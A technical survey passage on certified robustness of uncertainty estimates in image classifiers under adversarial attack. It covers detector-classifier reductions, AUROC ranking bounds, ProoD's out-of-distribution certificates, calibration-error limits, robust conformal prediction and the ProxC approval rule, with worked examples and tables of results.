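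To apply this test, he estimated that each detector's robust accuracy was at least 100% minus its rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks within a straight-line distance of 4.0, and misclassified 5% of clean images. This implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0, compared with 10% for the best known classifier at that distance. The detector's designers had tested it with adaptive attacks. On MNIST they reported robustness at a distance of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

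Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, 12 of which implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. The table shows five of the 14, all by researchers whose detectors appeared earlier.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
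| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in distance | 43% | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 in distance | 90% | 66% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

Passing this test doesn't show that a detector works. The noise detector by Roth and colleagues passed, but a later attack reduced its detection rate to 0%.

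The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives an inefficient detector that is robust at ε, which the consistency check approximates. Certified defences, whose robustness figures are proved, fit this relationship closely. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With the classifier at 8/255 and the detector at 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. In these cases, allowing rejection roughly doubled the perturbation budget that a defence could withstand at the same accuracy.

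The theorem does not rule out useful detectors. Since a classifier with 79% accuracy at 4/255 already exists, a detector with 79% accuracy at 8/255 would not be surprising. An efficient detector might exist even where every robust classifier is too slow to run. Pang and colleagues argued that their rectifying head could be easier to learn than a robust classifier.

Some attacks also fall outside the proof. It relies on the triangle inequality, which doesn't hold for the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers. The definition counts any rejection of an altered image as a success for the defence, so the theorem doesn't limit attacks that force rejections. It also doesn't cover attacks that raise the scores of existing mistakes, because images that the classifier already gets wrong count as failures from the start.

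### When a ranking is safe

Whether a confidence ranking survives an attack depends on the reachable ranges of the scores. Let l(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper ends of an input's range. A right answer a is certain to stay above a wrong answer b only if

l(a) > u(b)

If the attacker lowers the score of every right answer and raises the score of every wrong one as far as possible, the remaining AUROC, ignoring ties, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer's lowest possible score is above the wrong answer's highest. Suppose three right answers have ranges of 0.80–0.95, 0.60–0.90 and 0.45–0.75, and two wrong answers have ranges of 0.10–0.40 and 0.30–0.65. Four of the six pairs meet this condition, so the AUROC cannot fall below two thirds.

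For a rule with a fixed threshold, the condition is instead that no range crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two right answers are always accepted and the first wrong answer is always rejected. The attacker can decide whether the other two are accepted.

PGD only estimates the range of a score, so a guarantee needs limits that no attack can exceed. For a linear score, the limits are the original score plus or minus ε · (|v₁| + … + |v_d|). In the example with 3,072 inputs, the limits are 0.96 above and below the original score, so almost no pair of scores between 0 and 1 would be safe.

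Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a condition sufficient for a confidence score to resist their attack, and none of their scores met it. They also note that no existing certificate proves that a score will keep separating right answers from wrong ones with the answer held fixed.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) provides a ranking guarantee for a different task, anomaly detection. It smooths an anomaly score with random noise, then computes certified true-positive and false-positive rates at many thresholds. On one subset of its test images, the AUROC for separating normal from anomalous images could not fall below 0.982 for any change within a Euclidean distance of 0.2. The noise must be fairly weak because strong noise would hide the anomalies.

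### Limits on confidence for unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score should be low for an image unrelated to the classifier's task, even after an attacker alters the image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) guaranteed this by computing upper limits on a classifier's confidence. It used interval bound propagation, which replaces each input value with an interval and calculates the resulting intervals layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The intervals become too wide to be useful in deep networks, so the method needed a shallow classifier, which had only about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

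Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this problem by certifying only a small additional network. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary deep classifier and a five-layer discriminator that estimates the probability d(x) that an image belongs to the task. With K classes, the system gives class y the probability

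p(y | x) = d(x) · c_y(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

where c_y(x) is the classifier's own probability for y. Since c_y(x) cannot exceed 1, the confidence is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · d(x)

Interval bounds limit how high an attacker can push the discriminator's score, d. If d cannot exceed 0.2 within the attack budget and there are ten classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.28, whatever the deep classifier outputs. The added score helps because it is itself robust. Training the classifier on unfamiliar images also keeps its confidence on them low when there is no attack.

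The next table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images when the attacker can change each pixel value of the unfamiliar ones by up to 0.01 (about 2.6/255). Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unconfident on unfamiliar images but has no certified part.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Method | No attack | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
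| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Outlier exposure | 0.973 | 0.000 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | ProoD | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Outlier exposure | 0.923 | 0.000 | none |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | ProoD | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Animals from ImageNet | Aircraft | Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.004 | none |
| Animals from ImageNet | Aircraft | ProoD | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

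ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, almost the same as an ordinary classifier's 95.01%. The guaranteed values are very close to what the attacks achieved, so better bounds would add little. But the guarantees are weak. A value of 0.533 is hardly better than chance, and 0.197 allows most unfamiliar images to look more familiar than the real CIFAR-100 images.

These certificates cover only one direction of attack. An attacker may still lower the confidence of familiar images or raise the score of a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Meinke and colleagues also found that no current method, including theirs, could usefully guarantee what share of attacked unfamiliar images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. They point out that smoothed Dirichlet networks, the other certified option, are worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones even without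 an attack.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds a diffusion model that removes noise from the image, and reports better certified robustness for familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Limits on calibration error

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, studied how far an attacker can separate confidence from accuracy. With a budget of 2/255, their attack raised the expected calibration error of an undefended ImageNet classifier from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing any label.

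Their certificates start from a smoothed classifier. For every answer they use, smoothing guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance R and that the confidence stays between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The Brier score is the average of (cᵢ − zᵢ)², where zᵢ is the confidence and cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is largest when every right answer is at its lower limit and every wrong answer at its upper limit:

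worst Brier score = (1/N) · ( Σ (1 − lᵢ)² over right answers + Σ uᵢ² over wrong answers )

Suppose eight right answers each have a confidence of 0.9, which an attacker can lower to 0.7, and two wrong answers each have a confidence of 0.6, which the attacker can raise to 0.8. The Brier score is 0.08 without an attack and at most 0.20 with one.

The calibration error has no such simple formula because it compares averages within bins. For example, if one right and one wrong answer both have a confidence of 0.50, they share a bin in which accuracy and average confidence are both 0.5, so the calibration error is zero. If the wrong answer's confidence drops to 0.49 and this puts it in the bin below, each answer is compared with its own confidence and the error jumps to 0.495. The same change slightly lowers the Brier score, because the wrong answer is now less confident.

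Finding an exact limit therefore requires searching every way of assigning answers to bins. Emde and colleagues expressed this as an optimisation problem and solved it approximately. Their figure estimates the worst case but may be too low, so unlike the Brier limit, it is not a strict guarantee.

They also trained classifiers against attacks on calibration. The table compares the estimated worst-case calibration error on CIFAR-10 of the best classifiers from ordinary adversarial training with that of classifiers from the better of two versions of the new training. All these classifiers had a certified accuracy within three points of the highest found.

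| Straight-line distance | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Training against calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The new training helped most at larger distances, but an error of 0.471 leaves the confidence score with little meaning. The usual per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows larger distances than any in the table. Obadinma and colleagues also computed certified lower limits on confidence for images altered by their calibration attacks, but these varied too much between images to show a clear difference between the attacks.

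Even perfect calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no basis for choosing which answers to reject. The certified limits on individual confidences are more useful for ranking because they show which right answers must stay ranked above which wrong ones.

### Prediction sets that still contain the right label

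Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of labels instead of a single confidence value. It scores each possible label, for example by its softmax probability, and keeps every label whose score reaches a threshold q. The operator uses labelled examples to choose q for a target coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true label, such as 90%. A selection rule could accept an answer only if the set contains a single label.

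The usual guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so an attack can break it. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes the standard repair, which replaces each label's score with a provable limit on the score an attacker could produce. That paper gets the limit by using networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. Other methods get it from smoothing, which usually takes many passes per image.

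Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, needed only one noisy pass per image. They add random noise once to every labelled image and once to each new one, then bound the coverage of the whole procedure instead of each score. If the coverage on noisy images is β, then within a distance r it is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an attack could reduce coverage from 90% to 78%. To guarantee 90% under attack, the operator therefore sets the threshold for 96.3% coverage. Because the formula is convex in β, the bound holds for the average over all images, even though some are much easier to attack than others.

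The price of the guarantee is larger sets. These are the average set sizes for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guaranteed coverage of 90%:

| Straight-line distance | Average number of labels, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 10 |

At a distance of 0.75, the threshold has to be set for 99.7% coverage. About 200 labelled images are too few to estimate such a threshold, which is probably why every set contained all ten labels. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't predict the noise.

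Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack the images used to choose the threshold. Strengthening this attack changes the later coverage in a predictable direction, and a suitable strength keeps coverage near its target for a range of attacks. Adversarially training the classifier made the prediction sets smaller.

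### A limit on wrongly approved answers

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) applied similar reasoning to a thresholded confidence score. Its method, ProxC, approves an answer if the score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold λ. ProxC guarantees that, on average, the attacker can change the label and still get the answer approved for at most a chosen share α of inputs.

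To set the threshold, the operator first runs a full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images without a certificate can lead to a false approval, so the operator chooses the lowest λ that approves few enough of them. The permitted share is lower than α to allow for the attack. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and a distance of 0.14, it is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5 ) ≈ 2.7%

With 500 images, the rule may therefore approve at most 12 that lack a certificate, after a small correction for the sample size.

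On ImageNet at that distance, ProxC approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. The approval decision took one pass through the network instead of 1,950, although finding the label took another 50 passes with either method. At a distance of 0.5, ProxC approved 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate.

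The distances are very small. A distance of 0.14, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, changes each value by about a tenth of one brightness level. The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, so if the rule approves 56% of them, nearly 9% of the approved answers could have a changed label without breaking the guarantee. The rate for a particular class could be higher.

ProxC's guarantee compares the classifier's label under attack with its label on the original input, not with the true label. If the classifier was already wrong and an attacker only raises its confidence, the label hasn't changed, so approving it doesn't count as an error. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ACE or the attacks on vision-language models.
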